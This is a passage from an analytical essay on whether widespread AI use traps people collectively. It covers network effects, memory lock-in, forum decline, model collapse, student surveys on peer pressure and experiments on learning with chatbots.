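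How much this matters for AI depends on the size of the non-user cost, which nobody has measured. For TikTok, the gap between the two valuations was about $79 over four weeks. If the cost for AI were that high for every user, the mean value of AI would still be about $45 a month, but well over half of users would prefer a world without it. A cost of $12 a month would be enough to put the median user in a trap.

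Brynjolfsson and colleagues say theirs is not a full welfare analysis. They leave out companies' profits and any harms or benefits to others, giving digital addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, and faster or slower scientific discovery as examples. Their examples don't include the disadvantage of being the only one without AI, which affects their estimate more directly than any of them because each person's answer already reflects it.

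The growth in value is harder to attribute to peer pressure. Between the two surveys, the adoption rates the economists used rose by less than ten percentage points, while the median value at least tripled. Better models are a more natural explanation, and the one the economists favour. From March to July 2026, use spread further but the average value fell slightly, whereas pressure to keep up should have raised it. However, newcomers may use AI less and so value it less, which would lower the average even if existing users felt more pressure.

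Opinion surveys also leave open whether rising use shows real benefit. Only 16% of Pew's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on society. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, most people reported generally positive experiences with AI, but 51% of users said they at least sometimes felt lazy or felt they were taking shortcuts, and 69% of all adults expected AI to weaken human bonds. One would expect this combination of private benefit and public worry in a collective trap, but also among people who like their chatbot and fear for their jobs, and who might still not want AI to disappear.

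A better test would be to ask AI users the joint-shutdown question from the social media experiment. People in a trap would pay to have everyone around them stop along with them, while people who really benefit would still demand payment. Map apps passed this test, although their users demanded less for a joint shutdown than for giving up the apps alone. A useful product can therefore pass even if people who give it up alone are at a disadvantage.

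Nobody appears to have asked this question about AI with real money at stake. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers took bids for a week's access to AI assistants and promised to sell it at cost to anyone who bid enough, but each bid covered only the bidder's own access. The parents' bids in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues had the same limit, and the economists' question about a ban involved no money.

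The experiment would be harder to run for AI than for TikTok. Researchers can check whether a student has deactivated a TikTok account, but avoiding AI is harder to verify because search engines and other everyday software now include it. Students also compete with many people at other universities. A single course with its own grading curve might be the most practical place to try the experiment, because most of the disadvantage of not using AI would come from classmates, who could all stop together.

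## The view that AI assistants lack the pull of social networks

If people who go without AI lose little when others use it, most of what users would demand for giving it up is real benefit, and few of them can be in a trap. There are good reasons to expect that loss to be small. People who stop using ChatGPT can still keep in touch with friends who use it, whereas leaving Instagram can mean losing touch with friends who stay. A chatbot also works as well with one user as with a billion, unlike a social network, which is useless without other members.

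Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, compared generative AI with the search engines and social networks of the 2000s. They argue that network effects, products that improved with user data, and a price of zero helped a few companies dominate those markets. All three seemed weaker or absent in AI. *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the article, contrasts AI tools, which help individuals without connecting them, with Facebook, which became more valuable to everyone as others joined.

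The claim about price is the least convincing. The economists argued that AI models are expensive to run, so newcomers can still compete by charging less, but most users pay nothing. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, found that only 32% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan. Three of the four economists had advised technology companies on competition cases involving AI. However, the OECD also describes the market for AI models as dynamic, though it sees lasting risks to competition elsewhere in the industry.

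### Using several assistants

If people depended on one assistant as they depend on a social network, they would probably not use several. Asoni and colleagues surveyed business leaders about this. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users recruited mainly through online technology communities. Zou, of the company Profound, surveyed a broader group of American users.

| Survey | Respondents | Use of more than one assistant |
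|---|---|---|
| Asoni and colleagues, May 2025 | 281 people, answering for their organisations | 80% used several AI models |
| Awan and colleagues, late 2025 | 170 active users | 82% used two or more |
| Zou, June 2026 | 1,999 American users | About 80% had tried a second, and 43% gave different tasks to different assistants |

Only 0.5% of the people Asoni and colleagues contacted responded, so Zou's figures are the best guide to ordinary users. In Zou's survey, 86% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. Many people clearly use a second assistant more than once, even if fewer than half deliberately divide their work between assistants.

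Awan and colleagues go too far in concluding that switching costs are negligible. Using a second assistant is easier than leaving the first. When Zou asked people why they used their main assistant, Gemini users gave switching costs the lowest rating of any group, but still 2.9 out of 5.

### Data, app stores and memory

A search engine can learn from users' clicks which results were useful, so more searches lead to better results, which attract more searches. Asoni and colleagues think this is harder with chatbots because the exchanges are more complex. Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?*, also doubt that ChatGPT can rely on user data to become dominant. The effect might grow if companies learn more from users' ratings and corrections, but it would mainly help one AI company beat another. Someone who uses no chatbot is no worse off just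 because ChatGPT has improved.

Hagiu and Wright see more potential in network effects like those between iPhone users and app developers. In January 2024, OpenAI opened the GPT Store, where people can find versions of ChatGPT that others have built. More users could attract more developers, whose tools would attract more users. Hagiu and Wright consider ChatGPT's network effects weak so far, and suggest turning the store into a full marketplace for AI applications. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a marketplace would hold users for long: AI agents can cheaply reproduce much of an app catalogue, so a rival could fill its own store quickly.

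Stored memory may be a stronger reason for people to stay with an assistant. An assistant that remembers someone's projects and preferences becomes more useful over time, and switching to another means starting again. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that this makes a product harder to leave than ordinary business software. According to *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), leaving also becomes emotionally difficult when the stored history includes intimate matters, although a right to take the data elsewhere would help. Neither claim is based on a measurement of how many people stay for this reason. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is more optimistic because an agent could move a user's records to a new service. But even on that account, people may stay to keep a history they cannot export.

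In *没有App、14个人、免费用* ("No app, 14 people, free to use"), an article on a Chinese financial news site, Lin and Zheng distinguish stickiness from a network effect. People keep using a sticky product because it works well for them, while a network effect means they have to use it because others do. Their example is Instinct, a startup whose agent books hotels and changes flights for people who text or call it. By the founder's count, about 40% of users link a credit card after about three weeks, and about 80% of those who have linked a card or another sensitive account keep using the service. These users may find it hard to leave, but their linked accounts don't make it harder for anyone else to leave.

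### Agents that deal with other people's agents

Personal agents could create a network effect. In mid-September 2026, Instinct began letting a user's agent make plans and share files directly with the agents of that person's friends. The founder says agents have coordinated this way more than 300,000 times. If a group of friends arranges dinners through their agents, somebody has to remember to text the one friend who doesn't have an agent. That friend might miss a few dinners, and so lose out by not using an agent, much as people lose out by staying off social media.

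Lin and Zheng point out that this network works only between Instinct users, so it is limited by the company's size. The larger companies' agents could reach far more people. In September, Meta released an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, the same month. They were at first only for Pro subscribers, but OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers at no extra cost on 2 December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents this as a contest between the two companies.

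OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday tasks a dot can do, such as noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill, watching for apartments and rearranging volunteers' shifts. None of these tasks requires anyone else to have a dot. For agents that become more useful as friends adopt them, Instinct is therefore a better example than Dots, though still a small one.

If agents from different companies could deal with each other, people could choose any of them without losing contact with their friends' agents. Companies would find it harder to keep their users, but the pressure to have an agent of some kind could grow. Similarly, people can switch phone companies and keep calling the same friends, but living without a phone is much harder.

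### Leaving a company and leaving AI

Most of this evidence is about whether people can switch AI companies. A student who uses four chatbots is hardly locked in to any of them, but may still feel unable to hand in an unaided essay. Competition between AI companies does not help this student, and may make things worse if it leads to cheaper and better essay-writing tools. Conversely, someone whose assistant holds years of notes may be stuck with one company and still be glad that AI exists.

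Memory can also discourage people from giving up AI altogether, since they would lose their stored history. But they would lose it whether or not anyone else used AI, so this loss, like the difficulty of breaking a habit, does not by itself create a collective trap.

### Rivalry without a network effect

A trap requires only that adoption harm non-users, and rivalry can cause that harm without any network effect. In the weak-lead class described earlier, the chatbot works equally well however many students use it. As more classmates adopt it, users become worse off, whereas a network effect would make them better off. Non-users lose even more, so the gain from using AI rises. This could be why parents bid more for the same subscription when more teenagers used AI.

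Personal agents may bring this kind of rivalry into new areas. Suppose ten people want the same apartment, and one has an agent that watches the listings all night. That person can apply first. If all ten have agents, nine still don't get the apartment, and anyone who gives up their agent has little chance. Negotiating agents could have a similar effect when two people haggle over a used car, because a lower price for the buyer is a loss to the seller.

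A network effect is not enough to create a trap either. Map apps get better traffic data as more drivers use them, but hardly anyone in the social media experiment wanted a world without map apps. The view that AI lacks the pull of social networks may well be right about AI's network effects, and about tasks such as fixing a dishwasher, where other people's use of AI matters little. But a student still may not be able to safely ignore classmates' use of AI.

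### Human forums that lose their users

AI use can also harm non-users who aren't competing with anyone, by damaging something they share with users. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) models this for question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other. The title refers to a 1968 result that adding a road to a network can make journeys longer.

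In their model, people with questions choose between an AI system and a human forum in each of a series of rounds. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it. The AI system is better than the forum just after its company trains it on fresh data, but gets worse each round until the next training, as its knowledge goes out of date. Training costs money, and the company chooses when to train so as to maximise its profit. Users respond to how useful each option was in the previous round. If the AI system was then worth A and the forum F, the share of people who choose AI is

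e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βF))

where β is how strongly people respond to a difference between the two.

Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that the company's most profitable training schedule can leave users worse off than if the AI system did not exist, though it does not always. In their main numerical example, AI is worth 3 just after training, and its value halves each round after that. The forum is worth 1 when everybody uses it and nothing when nobody does. If the company trained only once, users would be worse off overall than with the forum alone after about six rounds. But the most profitable schedule has seven trainings in 20 rounds and leaves users better off than without AI.

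The result changes if we keep those values but suppose that everyone starts with AI and always picks whichever option was better in the last round. Taitler and Ben-Porat use this limiting case in another proof. An empty forum gives users nothing, so even badly outdated AI is better. The company keeps all its users without retraining the AI, so it has no reason to pay for retraining. Over 20 rounds, each user gets a total benefit of about 6 from AI, but would have got 20 from a busy forum.

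A user who returns to the forum alone finds nobody there. If everyone returned together once the AI system was out of date, they would want to stay, at least until the company retrained it. This resembles the weak-lead class, where a large enough group can escape without a rule to hold it together. Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest another remedy, in which a regulator limits how long the company can go between trainings.

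The model has only one AI company, but if there were several, a company that let its system become outdated would probably lose users to rivals. The surveys suggest that many people already use more than one assistant. Easy switching may therefore prevent this trap, although it does not free a student from a grading curve. Many assistants can also search the web for recent information, which makes old training data less of a problem. However, neither competition nor search helps much if people have stopped posting the answers that every AI company needs.

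Taitler and Ben-Porat cite a 2023 study of activity on Stack Overflow by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs as evidence that users are leaving. The model predicts that users will move to ChatGPT, but they would also move if AI simply gave better answers. To show a trap, researchers would need evidence that programmers now find it harder to get good answers overall. The model also treats the forum as passive, whereas Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. Such deals could give forums money to keep people contributing.

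### AI content that makes later models worse

AI use might also make future models worse, if people fill the internet with AI-written text and those models learn from it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) starts from experiments in which models lost accuracy and variety when researchers trained them on the output of earlier models.

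In their model, two people work on something together, such as a class assignment. Each can do their share by hand, use AI or do nothing. A share done by hand is worth b/2 to each of them and takes c_h in effort from the person who does it. A share done with AI takes less effort, c_a, and is just as good when hardly anyone uses AI. As the share of people using AI, x, rises, the value of AI work to each person falls to (b − mx)/2, where m is the strength of model collapse. People gradually copy whichever choice leaves a person better off.

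For some of the paper's parameter values, half of the population ends up using AI. Work by hand is worth 2.25 to each partner, and the effort subtracts 2 from the worker's payoff, so without AI everyone gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. Using AI subtracts only 1.5, so the first person to use it gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 1.5 = 3. But with m = 2, once half the population uses AI, a share of work done with AI is worth only 1.75 to each partner, so the average partner contributes 2. A person working by hand then gets 2.25 + 2 − 2 = 2.25, and a person using AI gets 1.75 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.25. Nobody can gain by switching, although everyone gets 0.25 less than they would if nobody used AI.

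Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever AI use and human work settle into a stable mixture. People who still work by hand put in the same effort as before but get less from their partners. AI users do no better than people who work by hand, or more people would switch, so everyone is worse off than before. An agreement not to use AI would need enforcement, because the first person to break it would raise their payoff from 2.5 to 3.

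The effects differ for other kinds of task:

| | Weak model collapse | Strong model collapse |
|---|---|---|
| People would do the task without AI | Everyone uses AI, and gains only if the effort saved outweighs the lost quality (medical diagnosis) | Some use AI and some work by hand, and all lose (journalism, fiction) |
| People would not do the task without AI | Everyone uses AI and gains (transcripts of meetings) | Some use AI and some do nothing, and all gain (notes explaining public code) |

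Habit can spread the harm from one task to another. If people who use AI for transcripts come to use it for fiction too, spending more time on transcripts can increase the total loss, even though AI is good for transcripts. In the main version of this argument, Baumann and colleagues assume a habit so strong that people must make the same choice for both tasks, but they report similar results for weaker habits.

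The mathematics is sound, but the evidence that m is large is weak. Baumann and colleagues cite studies that found AI-written text in Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers. These findings show that such text could enter training data, but not that it is making models worse. Models have improved a lot while AI-written text has spread, though they might have improved more without it. Companies can also filter their data, keep older human writing and continue offering an old model if a new one is worse. Baumann and colleagues think existing studies probably understate the danger, but admit that the decline is hard to quantify.

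They also treat a stable mixture of human and AI work as a sign that AI is doing harm. This is true in their model, where everyone is identical, but in real life a mixture may mean that some people enjoy writing and others don't.

Part of the argument holds even without model collapse. If AI work were always worth 1.8 to each partner, however many people used it, and the other numbers stayed the same, each person would still do better by using AI, whatever others did, but everyone would end up with 2.1 instead of 2.5. The trap arises because a person who uses AI saves all the effort but bears only half the loss in quality. If AI does the work better than that person would have done it by hand, as it now does for many tasks, the other partner benefits.

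### Observations that would settle the question

Researchers could test for a network effect by asking people to bid for an AI assistant that helps only with tasks where people don't compete, such as cooking and home repairs, and varying the share of each bidder's friends who use it. If bids stay flat as that share rises, the increase among parents probably came from rivalry or from general worry about falling behind. If bids rise, friends may be swapping tips, or bidders may be taking their friends' use as a sign of quality. Bidders who already know the assistant well should rely less on that sign. Researchers could also offer the same agent with and without the ability to coordinate with friends' agents, to see how much of the increase depends on that feature.

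Higher bids alone would not show a trap, so researchers would also need to follow people who abstain and ask users the joint-shutdown question about that task.

A company could test the effect of stored memory by letting a random group of users take their full history to any other assistant. If many of them switched but hardly any used AI less, memory would have been keeping them with the company, and something else would be keeping them on AI.

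Testing the models of shared resources requires different evidence. For forums, researchers could measure how long people now wait for a good answer to a question that AI cannot answer, such as one about a new software package. For model collapse, they could train two otherwise identical AI models, one on text from before AI writing became common and one on text from after, and compare them on tasks that do not depend on recent facts. This would give at least a rough estimate of m.

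## Whether students use AI because other students do

In Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's September 2026 survey, 39% of American college students said they felt they had to use AI because their peers did. This suggests that students feel some of the pressure that parents in the bidding experiments seemed to fear for them.

The national sample was 1,003 students at four-year colleges, who answered between 10 and 23 September through the polling company College Pulse. At Dartmouth, the economists emailed undergraduates from 8 June and offered each a $20 gift card. The 1,201 who responded were about a quarter of the student body. Another 332 students answered before starting at Dartmouth in the autumn.

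Pressure was about as common among Dartmouth undergraduates (40%) as in the national sample, but only 14% of incoming students reported it, according to Dartmouth (2026), which paid for the survey. This gap may not mean that college creates the pressure, because the incoming students were answering about high school, where 23% of them said that no class permitted AI, and most had probably finished competing for school grades. The economists plan to repeat the survey every year. If the same students report much more pressure after a year on campus, that will be better evidence that college creates it.

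Seventy percent of the national sample said AI had made take-home work unfair. Even if this group included everyone who felt pressure to use AI, at least 31% of all students thought the work unfair but did not feel that pressure. Some of them may avoid AI and accept a lower grade as a result. Others may use AI happily and still think it makes grades less fair.

### Own use and perceived peer use

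The pressure students feel depends on what they believe their classmates are doing. Whitford reported that in the national sample, those beliefs differed greatly from what students said about their own use, at least for the less respectable uses. The last column below divides the first figure by the second.

| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who say their peers do it | Own use as a share of peer use |
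|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% | 105% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Summarising assigned readings | 39% | 60% | 65% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% | 43% |
| Getting problem-set answers without trying to understand them | 11% | 49% | 22% |
| Pasting AI text with little editing | 8% | 50% | 16% |

The gap was even wider for essays at Dartmouth, which reported that 17% of undergraduates said they drafted them with AI, while 63% thought their peers did.

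A few visible cases could be enough to produce a gap this large. Suppose 8% of students paste AI text, and each student knows the habits of eight classmates. There is then about a 49% chance that at least one of the eight pastes. If students say "my peers do this" whenever they know of a single case, about 49% would say it, almost exactly the 50% in the table, even if the 8% figure is accurate.

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon acknowledge that students may be reporting the worst behaviour they have seen, but point out that the figures for other uses match well. This is a good reply, because if one case were enough for a yes, nearly every student would say that peers use AI to explain concepts, and only 58% did. But it isn't decisive, because people may notice and remember cheating more than legitimate uses.

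If the peer figures are instead roughly the true rates, many students must be hiding what they do. If half of all students paste AI text but only 8% admit it, about five in six of those who paste would have to be denying it. Among students who draft essays with AI, a little over half would have to be denying it.

*Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), an interview study with 19 computing students, found that most hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, some by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. Students who hide their use in person may well underreport it in surveys too. But concealment also means that students see little of their classmates' AI use, so their estimates of it are partly guesswork.

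The Hechinger Report described a similar gap at the University of Chicago, where 60% of 338 undergraduates said they used AI tools and 90% believed that the average student did. The researchers suspect that students under-report their use out of shame. In a separate survey of 98 undergraduates, respondents associated admitting to AI use with being lazy or unable to do the work alone. But the two Chicago figures may be consistent, because if 60% of students use AI, then the typical student does use it, as 90% believed.

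How much students overestimate their peers' general use of AI depends heavily on what counts as regular use. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. On average, students thought that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Among the same students, 62% said they used it at least a few times a month, so the economists found almost no gap. But only about 37% of the full sample used it at least a few times a week. If that is what "regularly" means, students overestimated their peers' use by more than 25 percentage points.

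The same problem arises in *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), which concluded that computing and engineering students underestimate how many of their peers use AI. About 75% of the students used AI for homework at least occasionally, and only half guessed that the share was that high. But only 32% reported moderate or very frequent use, and 85% thought that at least half of their peers used AI for homework, so students who had frequent use in mind would have been overestimating.

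Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon asked better questions on this point because they named specific tasks. But they asked students about their peers first and themselves second, and it is hard to say which way this pushed the answers. A student who has just said that everybody cheats may find it easier to admit cheating, or may want to look better than their peers.

In a British survey by HEPI (2025), a higher education think tank, 18% of students said they had included AI-generated text directly in their work. At Middlebury, a quarter of AI users said they used it to write essays. That is about a fifth of all students, close to the American figure for 2026. Students have many reasons to deny pasting in AI text with little editing, so the true share who do it is probably well above 8%, but for it to be 50%, implausibly many students would have to be lying.

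### Checking what students report

The economists Contractor and Reyes compared their survey with two studies of what people actually type into chatbots, one of academic conversations with Claude and one of ChatGPT histories from undergraduates at another American university. The mix of tasks was broadly similar, with explanations and information among the most common uses, and they concluded that embarrassment does not fully explain their results.

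That seems fair, but the comparison cannot show what share of students misuse AI. The Claude data count conversations, and a thousand conversations about essays could come from a thousand students or from fifty. The ChatGPT histories came from students who volunteered them, and students with something to hide were presumably less likely to do so. A better study would compare students' survey answers with their own records, and would need their consent before they knew which answers the researchers planned to check.

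Researchers can also protect each student's privacy by using a list experiment. Half the students, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have studied in the library after midnight", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have pasted AI text into an assignment with little editing". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of students have pasted AI text, though no student has individually admitted it. The method is imprecise, and with 500 students in each group the margin of error would probably be around 12 percentage points, but that is small enough to tell 8% from 50%.

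It might also help to ask each student how many of five particular friends paste AI text, if students tell close friends what they hide from classmates, as some of the computing students did. An average well above 8% would suggest under-reporting. If the average were near 8% and the same students still said that half the campus does it, that would suggest a false belief about strangers. The answers would be less useful if people who paste AI text are mostly friends with each other.

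### Whether publishing the figures would help

Dartmouth advises colleges to "lift the veil on AI use" by telling students what other students report, which it says may relieve the pressure to keep up. American colleges have tried something similar with alcohol. Students often overestimate how much their peers drink, and when warnings about binge drinking seemed to backfire, many colleges began to point out that most students drink moderately. The Hechinger Report notes that heavy drinking then declined, according to some public health officials, though it might have declined anyway.

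In the classroom model, announcing the true share of students who paste AI text would help more in the weak-lead class than in the strong-lead class. If weak-lead students believe that half the class does it and the truth is 8%, a believable announcement would bring their estimate below the 25% tipping point, and they would stop. In the strong-lead class, the announcement would reduce the pressure but would not change anyone's best choice.

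Suppose instead that half the class really does paste AI text and the college announces 8%. This could also work in the weak-lead class. If everyone believed the figure, everyone would have a reason to stop, and actual use would fall below 8%. But students have some idea of what their friends do, so many would not believe it. Those who did would stop while others carried on, and would get worse grades because they trusted the college.

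Publishing an accurate rate of AI use would not reassure every student. At Middlebury, students' guesses averaged close to the reported rate but varied widely. An announcement that 62% of students use AI would reassure someone who had guessed 90%, but it might worry someone who had guessed 30%. Colleges would probably do better to publish figures for particular kinds of misuse, where students' beliefs differ most from what students report, than for AI use in general.

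A college could test whether beliefs about peers affect behaviour by giving the figures to only some sections of a large course, then comparing how much pressure students in each group feel and how they do their work. This would not establish whether the published figures are true, so it would be worth doing only after one of the checks above.

Differences between colleges are weaker evidence of peer influence. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% of 1,433 American students surveyed in October 2025 used AI in their coursework at least weekly, and about one in five used it daily. By contrast, St. Olaf College's *Generative AI Usage in Education Infographic* (2026) shows that 13% of students there used AI often or very often, while 28% had never used it. If nobody wants to go first, one would expect a campus where few people use AI and few feel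 a need to start. But students at St. Olaf may also have different values, since 89% agreed that using AI to complete tests or assignments is dishonest.

Even national figures can differ widely. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reported that almost a third of more than 6,000 students at British universities did not use AI in their studies. HEPI has found that nearly all British undergraduates use it. Different samples and questions could explain much of the gap, but the figures still leave students with little idea of how many of their classmates use AI.

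### Usefulness, deadlines and habit

Students have many reasons to use AI that don't depend on other students. A student who uses a chatbot because it explains thermodynamics well would keep using it if the rest of the class stopped. One who uses it to meet a deadline would use it less if the instructor allowed another week, and one who uses it out of habit would probably use it even for ungraded work. If students use AI mainly to keep up with classmates, their use should fall when their classmates use it less.

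When surveyed about why they use AI, students most often cite its usefulness. British students most often told HEPI that AI saves them time and improves the quality of their work. At Middlebury, 68.5% of students said AI improved their understanding of course material, and 57% said it helped them finish assignments on time. In the 2026 American sample, 52% said that working back and forth with AI produced better results than either they or the AI would alone.

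These answers favour the real-benefit view, although "better quality" is ambiguous. A student may value a better essay for its own sake or because it will look better beside other students' essays. Students may also save time by skipping the part of the work that teaches them something. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a British study of why students use AI, found that students were submitting work they could not fully explain.

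The Middlebury answers about grades don't settle whether students are in a rat race. Only 37% of students said AI improved their grades, and 59% said it had no effect. This could mean that few students expect better grades from AI, and so that competition for grades isn't their main motive. But the answers also fit a rat race in which nearly everyone already uses AI, because users would gain no lead over one another and could truthfully report no improvement. To measure the disadvantage of not using AI, the survey would have had to ask what would happen to a student's grades if that student alone stopped using it.

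Pressure, including pressure from the institution, is more prominent in interviews. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 college students and found that deadlines, exam periods and grading led them to use AI even when they thought it undermined their learning. Social influences also contributed to their use. The sample is too small to show how common each motive is, but the study shows that competition with classmates isn't necessary for students to use AI against their own judgement about learning.

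Deadlines and competition may also be connected. Suppose an instructor notices that students now finish a four-hour reading assignment in two hours, and doubles its length. Students without AI then need eight hours. If they started using AI to keep up, they would correctly give the workload as their reason, but the workload would have grown because their classmates used AI. A survey that listed "deadlines" and "peers" as separate reasons would miss this connection. None of these studies shows that instructors have raised workloads in this way.

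Competition for grades could also help explain cheating. Kapoor, of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed a researcher who had studied AI misuse at selective research universities. The researcher suggested that students cheat because they need near-perfect grades for internships and graduate school, and because expensive degrees pressure them to finish quickly. Students who used AI more often also misused it more, but the researcher could not tell whether frequent use leads to cheating or students inclined to cheat use AI more. In an Inside Higher Ed survey described in Republic World's *Students See AI as Helpful but Fear It Weakens Thinking Skills*, students most often cited pressure to perform as the reason some people cheat. The question was partly about other people's motives, and such pressure can come from parents or a scholarship as well as from classmates.

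Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* describes qualitative studies in which teenagers did a simple written exercise, some with the option of using an AI tool. Of those who had the option, 72% did not use it. This is a small piece of behavioural evidence against a strong habit of using AI. It is consistent with students using AI mainly when marks or deadlines are at stake, but the exercise was easy, and pupils who know that researchers are watching may want to do the work themselves.

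Students' answers about rules are harder to interpret. At Middlebury, 52.5% said they would be likely to use AI if a course allowed it freely, and 13.3% if the course banned it. The drop doesn't necessarily show that most students feel little need for AI, because a ban makes AI riskier to use and also leads students to expect less use by their classmates. If the course only required students to cite AI, the share was 40.9%. That rule would not make AI less useful, so some students were probably put off by the trouble of citing it or by having to admit to using it.

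Some Middlebury students objected that bans are unfair because they put students who obey at a disadvantage to those who use AI secretly. An honest student in the strong-lead class is in this position. In the British survey of more than 6,000 students, 67% of AI users said they would not use it in an assessment if told not to, which suggests that up to a third of them might. An honest student would then have good reason to worry about a ban that nobody enforces.

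Fear of being accused of misconduct can keep students from using AI, even in ways that would help them. HEPI found that the risk of an accusation was one of the main things that put students off AI, and Packback, a company that sells writing software to colleges, found that false accusations were students' greatest concern about AI. Students may therefore feel pressure to keep up even where few of them use it.

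### Students who would ban AI

Fizz, a social media company for college students, surveyed students across 791 campus communities. Its press release *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can’t* (2026) reported on 17 November that 55.7% would permanently ban AI. Among those who used AI several times a day, 46.7% felt significant pressure to use it for fear of falling behind in the job market.

Only about one in five of the heaviest users would ban AI, so the headline does not describe them well. Most of the support for a ban must have come from students who use AI less or not at all. These students may have good reasons for wanting a ban, and some may be suffering from other people's use of AI, but those who do not use it are not trapped into using it.

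The two figures for heavy users also show that feeling pressure is different from wanting a ban. If roughly the same students answered both questions, at least a quarter of those who use AI many times a day felt significant pressure and would still keep it. They resemble the class with a lasting benefit. The one in five of these heavy users who would ban AI are better candidates for a trap.

Among all students who wanted a ban on AI, 35.4% cited environmental damage and data centres, and 11.4% cited job loss. A student who uses AI every day but wants it banned because of the electricity it consumes may be in a collective trap, much like a driver who dislikes traffic fumes. But this is not a rat race, and grading essays more fairly would not reduce the electricity use.

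There are also reasons to distrust the 55.7% figure. Fizz polled students in its own communities, who may differ from other students, and it benefits from findings that attract attention. Of the 9,727 people who answered the opening question, only 5,282 finished the survey. If students with strong feelings about AI were more likely to continue, the later answers would overrepresent those feelings. Students' answers also had no consequences for them, and the question covered all AI, including any medical or scientific uses they might want to keep.

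Eleven days before the release, Hale wrote in *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'* (2026) that students felt pressured to use AI and that many would ban it if they could. The article may be about the same survey, so counting it as separate support would be unwise.

Other surveys do find growing unease about AI, but no clear wish to be rid of it. Gallup found that anger about AI had risen among Americans aged 14 to 29 while excitement and hope had fallen, and that even daily users had not become more positive. In Britain, 49% of students said AI had improved their experience of university and 16% said it had made it worse, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Near universal’ student AI use leading to ‘polarised views’*. Those who said it had made things worse mentioned fairness, the erosion of skills, isolation and future employment.

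The British and Fizz results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. A student may be glad to have a chatbot while writing a dissertation, given that everyone else has one, and still think the world would be better without chatbots. A ban on all AI would also go much further than is needed to address students' complaints about graded take-home work. If researchers asked students whether they would give up AI for graded essays, provided their classmates did too, more of the heavy users might say yes.

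## Whether AI leaves students knowing more or only scoring higher

Higher marks mostly cancel out once the whole class has AI, but any gain or loss in learning remains. Whether b is positive in the classroom model therefore depends largely on whether students learn more with AI. Most students think AI harms their writing, but they may be wrong, so researchers have let some students study with AI and then tested them without it.

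### Two chatbots in Turkish maths classes

The parents in the bidding experiments read about one such test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practised maths problems in three groups. One group used GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. A control group practised without AI. All three then took a test without AI.

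| Compared with the control group | Practice problems | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% drop is relative to the control group's score, so if a control student scored 60, a similar student with GPT Base would have scored about 50. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and largely prevented this harm, but students who used it did not end up knowing more than those who practised alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated how much both groups had learned.

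Students were misled too. According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes an experiment with four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, on topics that made up about 15% of the course. The experiment could not show what happens when students use AI for years, or when they choose their own tools.

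### An after-school programme in Nigeria

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) found clear gains from a supervised programme in Benin City. They held a lottery among first-year senior secondary students, most about 15 years old, at nine public schools. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4. Teachers gave them opening prompts that told Copilot to act as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep them on task.

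On a paper test at the end, the lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the losers, enough to move an average student ahead of about 62% of the original group. That test included questions about AI and computers, which the sessions helped with. The gain in English alone was 0.24, and on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year, it was 0.21.

The students who were not selected had no after-school sessions, so the trial compared a combination of Copilot, a teacher and up to 18 extra hours of English with none of these. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra time with a teacher usually does little in large groups. This is plausible, but testing it would have required a group that had the same sessions without AI.

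Many students also missed the final test. About 64% of the winners took it, but only 50% of the losers did. The gain was still positive after the economists adjusted for this. The gain fell to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. But some losers got into the sessions anyway, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

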